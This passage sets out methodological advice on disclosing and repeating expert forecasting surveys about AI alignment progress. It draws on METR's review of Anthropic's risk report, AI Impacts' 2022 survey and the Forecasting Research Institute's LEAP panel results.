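Readers can find the weaknesses of a survey only if its organisers disclose how they ran it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that earlier researchers had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

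AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is a useful model because it reproduces the form that respondents saw, including the introduction. For an alignment agenda, the organisers should publish:

- every question in its original order, with the criterion, the assumptions and any alternative wordings
- how they chose the panel, how many people they invited, how many refused or dropped out, and what interests the members declared
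- each expert's anonymous answers from every round, with the date of each answer and the forecasts for AGI and for the agenda kept together
- the seed questions, the weights and the rule for combining forecasts, and when they chose them
- the outside AGI forecast they used, its definition of AGI, the day they recorded it, and their assumptions about correlation and time to adoption
- anything they had to leave out, and who asked for that

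METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of the last item. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR listed evidence it had seen but could not describe, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined.

A study should include the main condition in its headline figure, since readers may see nothing else. In a summary, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the qualifier "on well-specified tasks". An alignment study that found a 26% chance should state the outcome, the event or date it must precede, and when the experts gave the estimate.

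### When to ask again

Repeating a study on a fixed schedule gives comparable results, but a large change in AI progress can make the study out of date between rounds. The organisers could announce that they will also repeat it if a named AGI forecast moves by more than a year, if the measured pace of AI progress doubles, or if someone finds a way to pass the test without solving the problem. Choosing these triggers in advance stops them from repeating the study only after good news.

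News can even arrive while a survey is open. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts for all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Readers would need the date of each answer to tell who might have seen that result.

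The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, but 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. A repeated alignment study should also report individual changes, because the average can barely move when experts change their minds in opposite directions.
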